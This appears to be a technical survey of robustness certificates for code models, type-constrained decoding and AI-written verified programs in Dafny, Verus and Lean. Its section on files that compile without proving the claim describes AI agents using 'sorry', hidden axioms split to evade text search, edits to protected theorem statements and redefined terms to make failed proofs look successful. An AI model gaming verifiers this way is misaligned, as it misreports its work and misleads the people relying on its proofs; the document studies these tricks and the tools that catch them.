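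ReCode, a common test for models that write code, rewords the documentation, rewrites the syntax or changes the layout of the code in a prompt. *SemRep* (2026) trains a code model on pairs of equivalent programs and uses these edits to test whether the training makes the model more robust. It applies them to only one of its two benchmarks, because the other consists mostly of library calls, which leave little to rename or rearrange.

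### Renaming every variable to a canonical name

One of these edits can be made harmless without any verifier. Before the model reads a program, an ordinary piece of software replaces every variable name with a standard one, numbered in order of first appearance. The function

```
def pay(hours, rate):
    total = hours * rate
    return total
```

becomes

```
def pay(v1, v2):
    v3 = v1 * v2
    return v3
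```

The renaming software first parses the program and finds which declaration each occurrence of a name refers to, since two functions may each have their own variable called "total". It then names the declarations v1, v2 and so on, in order.

Write c(P) for the renamed version of program P and f for the model. The combined system answers g(P) = f(c(P)). Now let P′ be a copy of P in which someone has consistently renamed the variables. Renaming changes neither the order of the declarations nor which occurrence belongs to which declaration, so the third variable declared in P is also the third in P′, and both become v3. Therefore

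c(P) = c(P′), and g(P) = g(P′).

This proof does not depend on f, so it holds for a model of any size. It covers any number of renamed variables and any new names, and requires one pass over the program. The trusted base is the parser and the renaming software. The model must run deterministically on the renamed program, or two runs could differ even without an edit.

Replacing variable names with generic ones removes information that a model could use. When "distance_km + distance_miles" becomes "v1 + v2", a bug-detection model can no longer detect that the units don't match. A model that searches for security flaws likewise loses the clue in a name like "password". Comments that mention the old names stop making sense, and if the renaming software leaves comments in place, an attacker can still influence the model through them. Code models rely on such clues for much of their accuracy,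 which may be why developers don't use renaming everywhere, even though it offers a simple guarantee against changes to variable names.

Renaming can also change how a program behaves. Some Python programs look up a variable by a name stored in a string, and some callers pass arguments by name, as in pay(hours=3, rate=20). The system would still give the original and renamed programs the same answer, even if they behave differently.

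Other edits need other rules. If an attacker inserts the line "unused = 0" at the start of the function, that variable becomes v3 and "total" becomes v4, so the model receives different text. The software could first delete unused variables and then sort independent statements into a fixed order. The proof requires the rules to produce the same final text whatever order they run in, a property called confluence. No set of rules can bring all equivalent programs to the same form, because comparing the results would then decide program equivalence, which is undecidable.

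*SemRep* suggests that a trained model might itself convert edited code to a standard form. This could cover many more kinds of edit, but it would not guarantee robustness, since the model might convert two equivalent programs differently. *Fool Me If You Can* found that robustness depends heavily on how the code is normalised before it reaches the model.

### Certificates by random deletion

An attacker trying to hide malware can change some bytes in an executable file without changing what the program does. RS-Del (2023) certifies a classifier of such files against a limited number of byte edits. It is a form of randomized smoothing that makes noisy copies of the file by deleting each byte with probability p instead of adding Gaussian noise.

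The proof is shorter than the one for Gaussian noise. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes of a file x, which gives x′. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of those bytes from x. What remains then has the same distribution as it would if the method had started from x′ and removed the r replacements. Let μ be the share of votes for label A on x. At most 1 − pʳ of those votes can come from runs in which some of the r bytes survived, so at least μ − (1 − pʳ) come from runs in which none did. The label gets those votes on x′ too:

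μ′ ≥ μ − 1 + pʳ.

If the right side is above ½, the prediction is still label A. Inserting or deleting a byte weakens the guarantee no more than replacing one, so the same formula holds for every file within edit distance r.

With a deletion rate of p = 0.9 and a vote share of μ = 0.95, the certified distance is 5 bytes. Larger distances need a deletion rate close to 1. At p = 0.995, a label with 97.4% of the votes is certified for 128 bytes, and even a unanimous vote certifies at most 138. RS-Del reported 91% certified accuracy at a distance of 128 bytes for MalConv, a malware detector. As with Gaussian smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of being false.

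A classifier can still work after losing 99.5% of its input if the file is large enough. A one-megabyte file leaves about 5,000 bytes, which is apparently enough to recognise many kinds of malware. At the same rate, a source file of 2,000 characters would leave ten, too few for any model to determine what the program does.

Edit distance is also a poor match for the edits that preserve behaviour. Renaming an eight-letter variable that occurs 40 times can take 320 character edits, far beyond the certified distance, although canonical renaming removes the effect of the change. An attacker can also append thousands of unused bytes to an executable. The certificate is useful against an attacker who can change only a few bytes, but many attackers have no such limit.

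### Programmable transformations

ARC, from 2021, accepts a list of user-defined edits, with a limit on how often each may occur. A user might allow up to three synonym replacements and one deleted filler word in a sentence. ARC applies to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a fixed-size list of numbers, called the state, after each word.

Consider a 50-word sentence in which every word has five synonyms, with up to three replacements. There are about 2.5 million allowed versions. Many of them share a beginning, and ARC uses this to avoid listing them. For every position i and number of replacements j, it keeps one box that contains all states the network could be in after reading i words with j of them replaced. The box for (i, j) must cover two cases:

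- the network was in the box for (i − 1, j) and read the original word
- the network was in the box for (i − 1, j − 1) and read one of the synonyms.

That makes 204 boxes for the whole sentence. If the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the four final boxes, it is robust to every allowed version of the sentence. The method loses precision each time it encloses several sets of states in one box, so it may fail to prove a true property.

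The same scheme handles deletions, because a deleted word leaves the network's state unchanged. This is an advantage over methods that put a region around each embedding. Those methods cover substitutions, but deleting or inserting a word shifts every later word to a new position. The scheme does not carry over directly to attention-based models, because each token can attend to every earlier one and no fixed-size state summarises the input so far.

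### When the model writes the program

All the certificates so far concern a model that picks one answer from a short list. When the output is a program, it is much harder to define what should stay the same. The right condition is equivalent behaviour, but program equivalence is undecidable in general, as described above. Requiring identical text is too strict, since a model could correctly write "a + b" for one prompt and "b + a" for a reworded one.

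One way to make the problem finite is to consider only the tokens a language model is most likely to generate. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) observed in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* that typically only a few tokens have a substantial chance of being chosen at each step. Their tool, LLMchecker, follows at most the k most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability α, so the possible texts form a finite tree. A model checker can then examine every path through the tree and calculate the probability that the text has a given property.

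The tree grows quickly, with three options at each of ten steps giving 59,049 texts. If it keeps 95% of the probability at each step, it covers about 60% of the model's output probability after ten tokens and less than 1% after 100. The calculation is exact for a generator restricted to the tokens in the tree, but only for the single prompt at the root.

Sampling scales better. A tester can draw prompts at random from a defined collection, apply a random permitted edit to each, have the model write a program and run tests on it. If all of 1,000 sampled programs pass, the true failure rate is below 0.69% with 99.9% confidence, because a higher failure rate would produce 1,000 straight passes less than one time in a thousand. If 950 pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a true pass rate of at least 89.1% with the same confidence. Neither bound requires assumptions about the model, so both apply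 to systems that only their developers can inspect.

Unlike randomized smoothing, this sampling has no theorem that extends its result to nearby inputs. The confidence interval covers only the average failure rate over the tester's collection of prompts. A rate of 0.69% still allows 6,900 failures in a million requests, and an attacker can search for the prompts that cause them. If users' requests differ from the tester's collection, even the average may be wrong. A program can also pass the tests and still be incorrect.

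Certificates specifically for code generators seem to be rare. Most work on code models under program edits measures failures or trains models to fail less often, as *SemRep* does. LLMchecker's guarantees concern text in general and do not establish that a generated program works. A proof about a particular program can provide more certainty about it than any current guarantee about the model that generated it.

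## Code generation restricted to well-typed programs

Constrained decoding can enforce some properties of a program while a model is writing it, so they need no separate proof afterwards. It blocks every token that can't lead to a valid program. Its most advanced use so far is in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which each expression has a type, such as number or string. The TypeScript compiler rejects a program that, for example, passes a number to a function that requires a string.

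### Blocking tokens

Write p(t | s) for the probability that a language model gives to token t after a partial program s. Constrained decoding draws the next token from a different distribution:

q(t | s) = p(t | s)/Z if some valid program begins with s followed by t, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The model may stop only when the text is a complete valid program. The guarantee follows by induction, much like Hoare's division proof. The empty text can be extended to a valid program, and each allowed token preserves this property, so any program that the model finishes is valid.

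Early systems treated output as valid if it was grammatical. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. After `f(1, 2` it would allow a closing bracket but not a semicolon. Tokens don't always match the grammar's symbols. For example, one token may contain two brackets and a semicolon. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that handling this mismatch badly can significantly lower accuracy.

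Restricting a model's output to a grammar guarantees only that the code is syntactically valid. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that syntax errors made up only 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript written by six models, while type errors made up the other 94%. The context-free grammars that parsers use can't rule out type errors, because whether `x.length` is allowed depends on how the program declared `x`.

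### The prefix property

An ordinary type checker can't check code while a model is still generating it, because it works only on complete programs. Suppose a number is required and the model has written `1 + myString`. If the expression ends there, it has the wrong type, but Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChopChop* that the model may be about to write `1 + myString.length`, which is correct. A checker used during generation therefore has to determine whether any continuation has the required type.

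Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that reads the program one character at a time. Its states record the declared variables, their types and the type required at the current position. It can be in several states at once. For example, if `x` is a number and `xy` is a string, both types are still possible after the character `x`. The automaton has the prefix property, meaning that from every state it can reach, some continuation leads to a complete well-typed program. To test a token, the checker feeds the token's characters to the automaton and accepts the token if any state remains.

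Maintaining this property requires a search whenever an expression has one type and its context requires another. The search treats types as points in a graph and operations as arrows between them. From number to string, one path is

number → (access toString) → => string → (call) → string,

where `() => string` is the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Any path the search finds corresponds to real code, because simple values such as 0 or "a" can fill in the arguments.

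The graph can be infinite. For example, a number has a method valueOf that returns a number, this method has its own valueOf, and so on, which produces ever deeper function types. The search therefore skips complicated function types unless they lead to a basic type that it hasn't reached yet. Because it may miss a valid path this way, the checker is incomplete and rejects some valid programs. It is still sound, since it never accepts a dead end.

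### A partial call

One task in MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, asks for a function that tests whether a text represents an integer. Suppose the model has written:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable num is a number, but parseInt requires a string as its first argument.

| Next text | Verdict | Reason |
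|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejected | the call is still open |
| `()` | rejected | num is a number, so the program can't call it |
| `)` | rejected | the argument would be a number |
| `, 10)` | rejected | the first argument would be a number |
| `ber` | rejected | the program has declared nothing called "number" |
| `.toString()` | allowed | the argument becomes a string |

A grammar would rule out only the semicolon. Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With type constraints, it wrote `.toString()`. The type constraints would also allow a single dot, because `toString` can follow it. The statement can't end when the call closes, because `parseInt` returns a number and `is_int` must return true or false. The model has to add something like `=== num`.

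The checker is stricter than TypeScript in rejecting `ber`, because TypeScript lets a program call a function before the line that declares it. The model could have written `parseInt(numberToText(num))` and defined `numberToText` further down. The checker doesn't support user-defined classes, most imports, or forward references like this one.

### Fewer compilation errors

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma 2, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. The models wrote functions for 159 tasks from HumanEval, another collection of programming exercises, and 384 from MBPP. Each model attempted the HumanEval tasks four times and the MBPP tasks once. Added up over the six models, the numbers of programs that failed to compile were:

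| Tasks | Programs | No constraints | All syntax errors fixed | Type constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| MBPP | 2,304 | 248 | 233 | 117 |

The share of programs that passed the benchmarks' tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% on MBPP. There was little room for improvement because about nine in ten programs already compiled. The relative gain was 5.0% when the models translated functions from Python and 37% when they repaired programs that hadn't compiled, though the repair gain was from a low base. Gemma 2 2B, for example, went from 11.6% to 20.9% on the HumanEval repairs.

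Constraints increased the median time per task by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The checker tests only the token the model samples, and the model samples another if that token fails. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the first token sampled passed 99.4% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary at every step, as earlier systems did, made every task exceed a five-minute limit.

The experiment favoured the constraints in one respect. To make up for the checker's missing features, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the failures, so the constraints couldn't spoil a program that already worked. They also didn't test a second attempt without constraints, which would probably have fixed some of the failures too.

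Most of the remaining errors came from programs that the model never finished. The guarantee covers only finished programs, and a model can fail to finish one after the checker blocks its most likely token. In one case, CodeLlama began to call `sort` on a number. After the checker blocked this, the model generated `toString` instead and kept adding calls to the same expression.

### Constraints that make programs worse

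Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same checker and models with the constraints on from the start. They repeated every HumanEval task ten times at each of three temperatures, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At the lowest temperature, the share of programs that passed the tests was lower with constraints for every model:

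| Model | No constraints | Type constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% |

Qwen2.5 32B even produced fewer programs that compiled, 90.9% compared with 98.1%, partly because constrained generation more often ran out of time or tokens.

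The main cause was the checker's incompleteness. In one task, Gemma 2 2B started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it had not yet defined. The checker blocked the rest of the name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program was well typed but incorrect. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that this model wrote without constraints.

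The two studies are compatible. Type constraints can fix programs that would otherwise fail to compile, but this checker does more harm than good when it also constrains programs that would have compiled without it. It is therefore sensible to generate code without constraints first and apply them only if the result fails to compile.

Biagiola and colleagues also tried to train the models to stay within the checker's subset of TypeScript. This raised Qwen2.5 32B's constrained result on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without constraints. In a separate test with a complete grammar for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, Gemma 2 2B matched the reference file exactly in 48.1% of cases, up from 31.3%. But small omissions from a grammar can greatly reduce accuracy. Forbidding the optional space before an equals sign cut the exact matches of a newer model,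 Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, from 62.5% to 1.9%.

### Distortion of the output distribution

Blocking tokens can distort a model's output even if the checker is perfect. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The valid strings are 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. All strings are equally likely under the model, so each of the 17 valid ones should have probability 1/17. Under constrained decoding, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and every later digit must then be 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

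The undistorted distribution keeps the relative probabilities of the valid programs:

p(s | valid) = p(s) / (total probability of all valid programs).

To sample from it one token at a time, a decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would finish validly after that token. In the example, this gives ½ × 1/16 for a first digit of 0 and ½ × 1 for a first digit of 1. Rescaling these gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17.

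For real programs, that chance depends on an enormous number of continuations, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical. It instead enforces the grammar while training the model. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed, approaches the undistorted distribution as it draws more samples. *The Parser Already Knows* corrects the probabilities with information from the parser.

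Such a correction should help with the palindrome task. Most of the likely continuations of `is` are invalid, so the decoder would be more likely to produce programs that test for palindromes without calling a new function. It still couldn't produce the program the model originally rated most probable, because the checker would reject it.

### Other properties and kinds of model

Mündler's checker has TypeScript's rules built into it. ChopChop is more general because its users supply a grammar and rules for discarding unwanted programs. In one example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After `1+2`, ChopChop rejects another plus sign because 2 is even, but it allows another digit because the number could still become 221. Nagy and colleagues used the system to enforce types in part of TypeScript and to make a model write programs equivalent to a given one. ChopChop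 counts a program as equivalent only if a fixed set of rewriting rules can turn it into the original. *AGDecode* (2026) extends constraints to safety properties, such as never dividing by a number that might be zero.

Diffusion language models fill in the blanks of a text in any order, so there is no single prefix to check. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) instead checks whether the remaining blanks can be filled so that the grammar accepts the text, and applies this to C++ and JSON. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) avoids distortion within each filling step, but handles only simpler patterns, which can't express arbitrarily deep nesting of brackets. Both methods enforce syntax but don't check types.

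### Current models

The benefit of constraints shrinks as models improve. Enforcing the complete TOML grammar did not increase exact matches for Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, because the model made syntax mistakes in only 0.2% of cases, not counting timeouts. A current model would probably also gain little from type constraints on short TypeScript functions. Most commercial models can't use an external checker of this kind, because their providers don't reveal the probability of every possible next token. The providers could build such checks into their own systems, as some have done for JSON.

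Harder languages, such as Rust, leave more room for improvement. Rust has strict rules about when a program may use or change memory, and its compiler has more than 600,000 lines of code, so rewriting all its checks for partial programs would be impractical. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) uses the existing compiler instead. The tool closes the open brackets of a partial program, fills in missing code with placeholders that fit any type, and compiles the result.

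In one example, a model writes a Rust function that stores a reference, `tag`, to the beginning of a message, deletes that part of the message and then uses `tag`. The error becomes unavoidable once the model writes a dot after `tag`. Constrained decoding could only block the dot, which would leave the model with an unnatural continuation. Generative compilation sends the compiler's error message to the model, so the model can go back and store a copy of the text.

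The method needs no token probabilities, so Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues could also test it on closed models. They gave seven models two kinds of task, translating C code to Rust and using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, the method reduced compilation errors and improved correctness compared with feedback on finished files. Current models evidently still make enough errors in Rust for early checks to help. However, the method doesn't guarantee that the model will fix an error, and it misses some dead ends until the model has written more code.

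### What a well-typed program can still do

TypeScript's type system is not sound, so a program that compiles may still fail with a type error when it runs. For example, the compiler accepts these two lines under its default settings:

```
const xs: number[] = [];
xs[0].toFixed();
```

The type checker treats xs[0] as a number because xs is a list of numbers, but the list is empty, so xs[0] is undefined and the program crashes. Mündler and colleagues based the core of their checker on a type-safe part of TypeScript, but their full version also supports lists and type assertions, which let a programmer override the compiler.

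A sound type system would still allow programs that return wrong answers. In one published example, DeepSeek Coder 33B was writing a function to find a number's largest divisor, and its loop could end without returning anything. The type check rejected a function that ended there, so the model added `return 1`. That was reasonable, but `return 42` would also have passed, because the type requires only a number. In Biagiola and colleagues' evaluation, 91.8% of Gemma 2 2B's unconstrained programs compiled, but only 35.7% passed the tests. Ruling out programs that are well-typed but wrong requires a specification of what the function should compute and a proof that the code meets it.

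## Language models that write programs with proofs

In vericoding, a language model writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published the largest set of such tasks in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. It contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus and 7,141 for Lean.

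One task involves large numbers like those used in cryptography. Each number is represented as a list of bits, lowest bit first, so [0, 1, 1] stands for 6. The model has to write a function `add` that takes two valid lists and returns a valid list whose value is the sum of theirs. The specification defines "valid" and "value" but gives no method of addition, so the model has to find one and prove that it works.

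### Two routes to a proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus adds a similar verifier to Rust. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and hints in the code. The verifier converts these and the code into logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver proves every condition, the program meets its specification. The programmer doesn't have to write out the proof, but when the solver fails, they have to work out which hint to add.

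In Lean, the specification is a theorem about the program. The author proves it with tactics, commands that carry out steps such as starting an induction or simplifying an equation. The tactics produce a complete proof, which the kernel checks. This usually takes more writing than using an SMT solver, but users don't have to trust the solver, and the kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces.

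### A loop and its invariant

This Dafny program adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The line with `requires` is the precondition and the line with `ensures` is the postcondition. The `invariant` lines state what stays true from pass to pass, like the equation in Hoare's division proof. These loop invariants lead to three conditions:

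- Start: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ n and 2 · 0 = 0 · 1.
- One pass: if i ≤ n, 2s = i(i + 1) and i < n, then i + 1 ≤ n and 2(s + i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2).
- End: if i ≤ n, 2s = i(i + 1) and i ≥ n, then 2s = n(n + 1).

The first is immediate. The equation in the second holds because 2(s + i + 1) = i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1). In the third, i must equal n. Dafny also checks that the loop stops. The loop does stop, because n − i shrinks with every pass and can't fall below zero.

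If the programmer had left out the invariant i ≤ n, the solver could find a counterexample to the last condition. The values i = 5, n = 3 and s = 15 satisfy the condition's assumptions, but 2s is 30 and n(n + 1) is 12. Dafny would reject the program even though it never reaches such a state. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write the code easily but have more trouble with invariants and other parts of the proof.

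A Lean author would more likely define the sum by recursion and prove 2s = n(n + 1) by induction on n. The induction step uses the same algebra as the condition for one pass.

*WybeCoder* (2026) brings programs with loops into Lean and combines automatic and interactive proof. At small computing budgets, this raised its score on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, from 15% to 55%.

### Specifications that are too weak

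A proof guarantees only what the specification states. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires the output r to be in ascending order:

for all i < j: r[i] ≤ r[j].

If a specification requires only that the output be sorted, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The verifier would be right to accept that function. Requiring the output to have the same length and the same distinct values as the input is still not enough. Given [3, 1, 3], the function could return [1, 1, 3]. The specification should also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both lists. The only possible output for [3, 1, 3] is then [1, 3, 3].

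Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. Models had met some of the weak specifications with trivial solutions.

A specification can also give away the answer if it defines the correct output with a function that the program may call, because the model can then write a program that just calls that function. Dafny and Verus let users mark such a function as "ghost", so that proofs can use it but running code cannot.

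### Generating, checking and repairing

The model receives a file that contains the specification and gaps for the code and proof. Software inserts the model's answer, searches it for forbidden shortcuts and runs the verifier. If the file fails, the model gets it back with the error messages and tries again. If the sum program lacked the invariant i ≤ n, Dafny would report that it could not prove the postcondition, and the model could then add the invariant. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five tries per task, or ten for the big-number tasks.

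The verifier's result can also serve as a reward in training. The model generates many candidate proofs, the verifier checks each one, and training makes outputs like those that passed more likely. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes training steps that each sample thousands of candidates. Training this way requires no human grading, but any gap in the check affects what the model learns. If the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in ascending order, the model would receive full reward for a program that always returns an empty list.

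### Results in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models without any special training. Their headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if at least one of the nine solved it. Single models did considerably worse:

| Language | Best single model | Its success rate | Solved by any of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44% |
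| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 27% |

Models did worse in Verus than in Dafny, probably in part because Verus checks for overflow, while Dafny's integers have no size limit. With 32-bit signed integers, the sum program overflows once n reaches 65,536, so Verus would reject it unless the precondition excluded such inputs. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models struggled with Lean because they had trained mostly on mathematical theorems. They also point out that people who write Lean see the proof state constantly, while the models got feedback only five times.

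Models did better when the program already existed. DafnyBench removes the invariants and other hints from Dafny programs, and the model has to restore them. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%, and all the models together reached 96%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this as progress on localised repair, which is a narrower task than writing a verified program.

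Adding a description in ordinary language gave no significant improvement on the VERINA tasks, the only ones on which Bursuc and colleagues tested it. The share of tasks solved by at least one model fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. When the specification is weak, a description may well lead the model to write the intended program instead of a trivial one, but the test couldn't detect this because both count as solved.

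Earlier in 2025, VERINA had scored each stage separately. The best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, but a successful proof for only 3.6%. A sound and complete specification allows every correct output and no incorrect one.

### Results in 2026

Proofs are no longer the main obstacle on short programs. The clearest evidence comes from CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 programming problems. For each problem, the model must write a specification from a description, prove that specification equivalent to a human-written reference, write the program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all four steps for more than one problem.

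Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three coding agents on CLEVER: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. The agents could run Lean and search its library as they worked. The best agent succeeded on 59 problems by CLEVER's own rule. However, Claude wrote a defensible specification and a program that provably met it on 151 of the 157 solvable problems (96.2%), compared with 90.4% for GPT-5.4 and 75.2% for Kimi.

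Claude therefore nearly saturates CLEVER only under the more generous count. That count relies on the agents' own judgement of which specifications were defensible, although the researchers inspected Claude's. A stricter test uses the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect. GPT-5.4 proved its program correct against the reference on 72 of them, and Claude did so on 70.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran part of the vericoding benchmark on 423 Lean tasks chosen for the quality of their specifications. Using the 2025 procedure with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, hardly more than GPT-5's 22.5% in the original study. Yao then turned reasoning on, kept earlier attempts in the conversation and let the model search Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% within 10 model calls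 and 95.0% within 50.

Making more calls helped most on the 62 big-number tasks. GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of them after 10 calls, 20 after 20 and 42 after 30, and it finished with 54. Yao suggests that the model keeps using its first strategy for a while before it finds a better one. More calls helped GPT-5.4-mini less, and it had solved only 11 of these tasks after 50 calls.

Results on VERINA depend heavily on the set-up. In Yao's experiment, where the model receives the specification and writes the code and proof, GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of the tasks. *P³* (2026) reports 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 as a plain agent and 74.6% when it planned the program and proof together. The two experiments used different models, tools and instructions, so they don't show which model is better.

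*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents have also proved every theorem in VeriContest, a set of competitive-programming problems in Rust. The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, at a median of three minutes and about one dollar each. The team verifies code for customers and says it doesn't yet know how well the method transfers to that work, where someone must write the specifications from scratch. VeriBench is closer to that situation because it starts from ordinary Python programs and the model must write the Lean code, specifications and proofs.

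Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) contains 43 Lean projects with several modules each. The best agent fully solved 27 and proved over 80% of the individual specifications, but it often failed to find invariants that several functions share or to build up a reusable set of lemmas. On Lean4Commit0, another collection based on real software libraries, *P³* reports 22.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 with joint planning.

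### Files that compile without proving the claim

A model may submit a file that the verifier accepts but that doesn't prove the intended claim. The simplest way to do this is to leave out part of the proof. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean compiles the file with only a warning. In Dafny and Verus, `assume(false)` has a similar effect, because every statement follows from a false assumption.

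Lean also lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a file defines a harmless-looking command that secretly adds an axiom, then uses the axiom to prove 1 = 2. This has also happened in practice, when an AI agent's submission to a mathematics benchmark assembled the word "axiom" from two pieces, so a text search for the word would have missed it.

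An extra axiom isn't always an attempt to cheat. For example, Lean's `native_decide` tactic settles some claims by running compiled code, then adds an axiom that the compiled result is right. But the rules on axioms can change a model's score. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a software verification test under the benchmark's rules, but 89 when proofs with disallowed axioms didn't count.

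A model can also change the statement it has to prove. Sosso and colleagues found that Kimi often edited protected parts of the file, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits made failed attempts look successful, until the researchers added a check that restored the original text. A subtler method is to leave the theorem's text unchanged but redefine a term in it. If a file redefines `sqrt(r)` as r, Lean will accept a proof that `sqrt 4 = 4`.

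Finally, the specification may be vacuous. If a precondition requires both x > 0 and x < 0, no input satisfies it, so every program meets the specification.

### Checks on AI-written proofs

AXLE, a free online service from the company Axiom Math, includes a tool called `verify_proof` for such cases. It takes the model's file and a separate file with the theorem to be proved. It rejects the proof if the proof

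- contains `sorry`
- depends on any axiom other than three standard ones in Lean
- proves a theorem that differs from the one in the separate file
- uses code marked "unsafe", which can bypass the kernel.

The tool examines what Lean has built as well as the text, so it catches the hidden axiom and the false `sqrt`, which Lean stores internally as a different function with a longer name.

`verify_proof` relies on every theorem and definition in the file having passed through the kernel. But a file can use Lean's own programming features to add a false theorem with kernel checking switched off. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, and SafeVerify, an independent tool, detect such theorems by sending everything through the kernel again.

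The extra checking is slow. Xin and colleagues ran all three tools on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users. The median time was 0.97 seconds for `verify_proof`, 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 seconds for Comparator, which timed out on 62 requests. On the other 938, Comparator and `verify_proof` gave the same verdict.

That agreement is limited evidence that accepted proofs are valid, because 880 of the 938 were rejections. Comparator confirmed all 58 proofs that `verify_proof` had accepted, but a sample that small can't rule out that up to about 5% of the proofs accepted in such traffic are invalid. AXLE's users also have little reason to attack the tool, whereas a model might discover a trick during training that people rarely use. It would be sensible to run `verify_proof` during training and Comparator on any proof that people will rely on.

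These tools also assume that the kernel has no bugs and that the separate file states the right theorem, so a vacuous specification passes all of them. One remedy is to require an example, such as an allowed input or a program known to be correct, before accepting a specification. Ordinary tests on the finished program also help. Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark includes some for this purpose and hides them from the model, which could otherwise write a program just to pass them.

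### Errors in the benchmarks' specifications

Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Sosso and colleagues found flaws in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications. The list of flaws came from Claude's results, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them independently found nearly all of the same flaws. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

| Error | Problems affected | Example or effect |
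|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | the midpoint of the range instead of the median |
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | no program can meet the specification |
| Missing brackets | 12 | Lean groups the conditions differently than intended |
| Missing constraint | 8 | the specification allows wrong outputs |
| Rounding in whole-number arithmetic | 4 | 3 − 5 is 0 for Lean's natural numbers |

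The second error is easy to make. Suppose a function f should return a positive result for every positive n. The correct form is "for every n, if n > 0 then f(n) > 0". Writing "for every n, n > 0 and f(n) > 0" instead makes the specification false at n = 0, whatever f does.

Writing a program and proving it correct exposes only about half of the flaws in a problem's reference or supporting definitions. Claude still produced a program and a valid proof for 34 of the problems with such flaws, most easily when the flaw weakened the specification. Comparing two independently written specifications revealed far more of them.

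Some tasks were impossible for other reasons. One was to write a function based on the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. Proving the function correct would essentially require proving that the sequence reaches 1 from every positive integer, which is an open problem.

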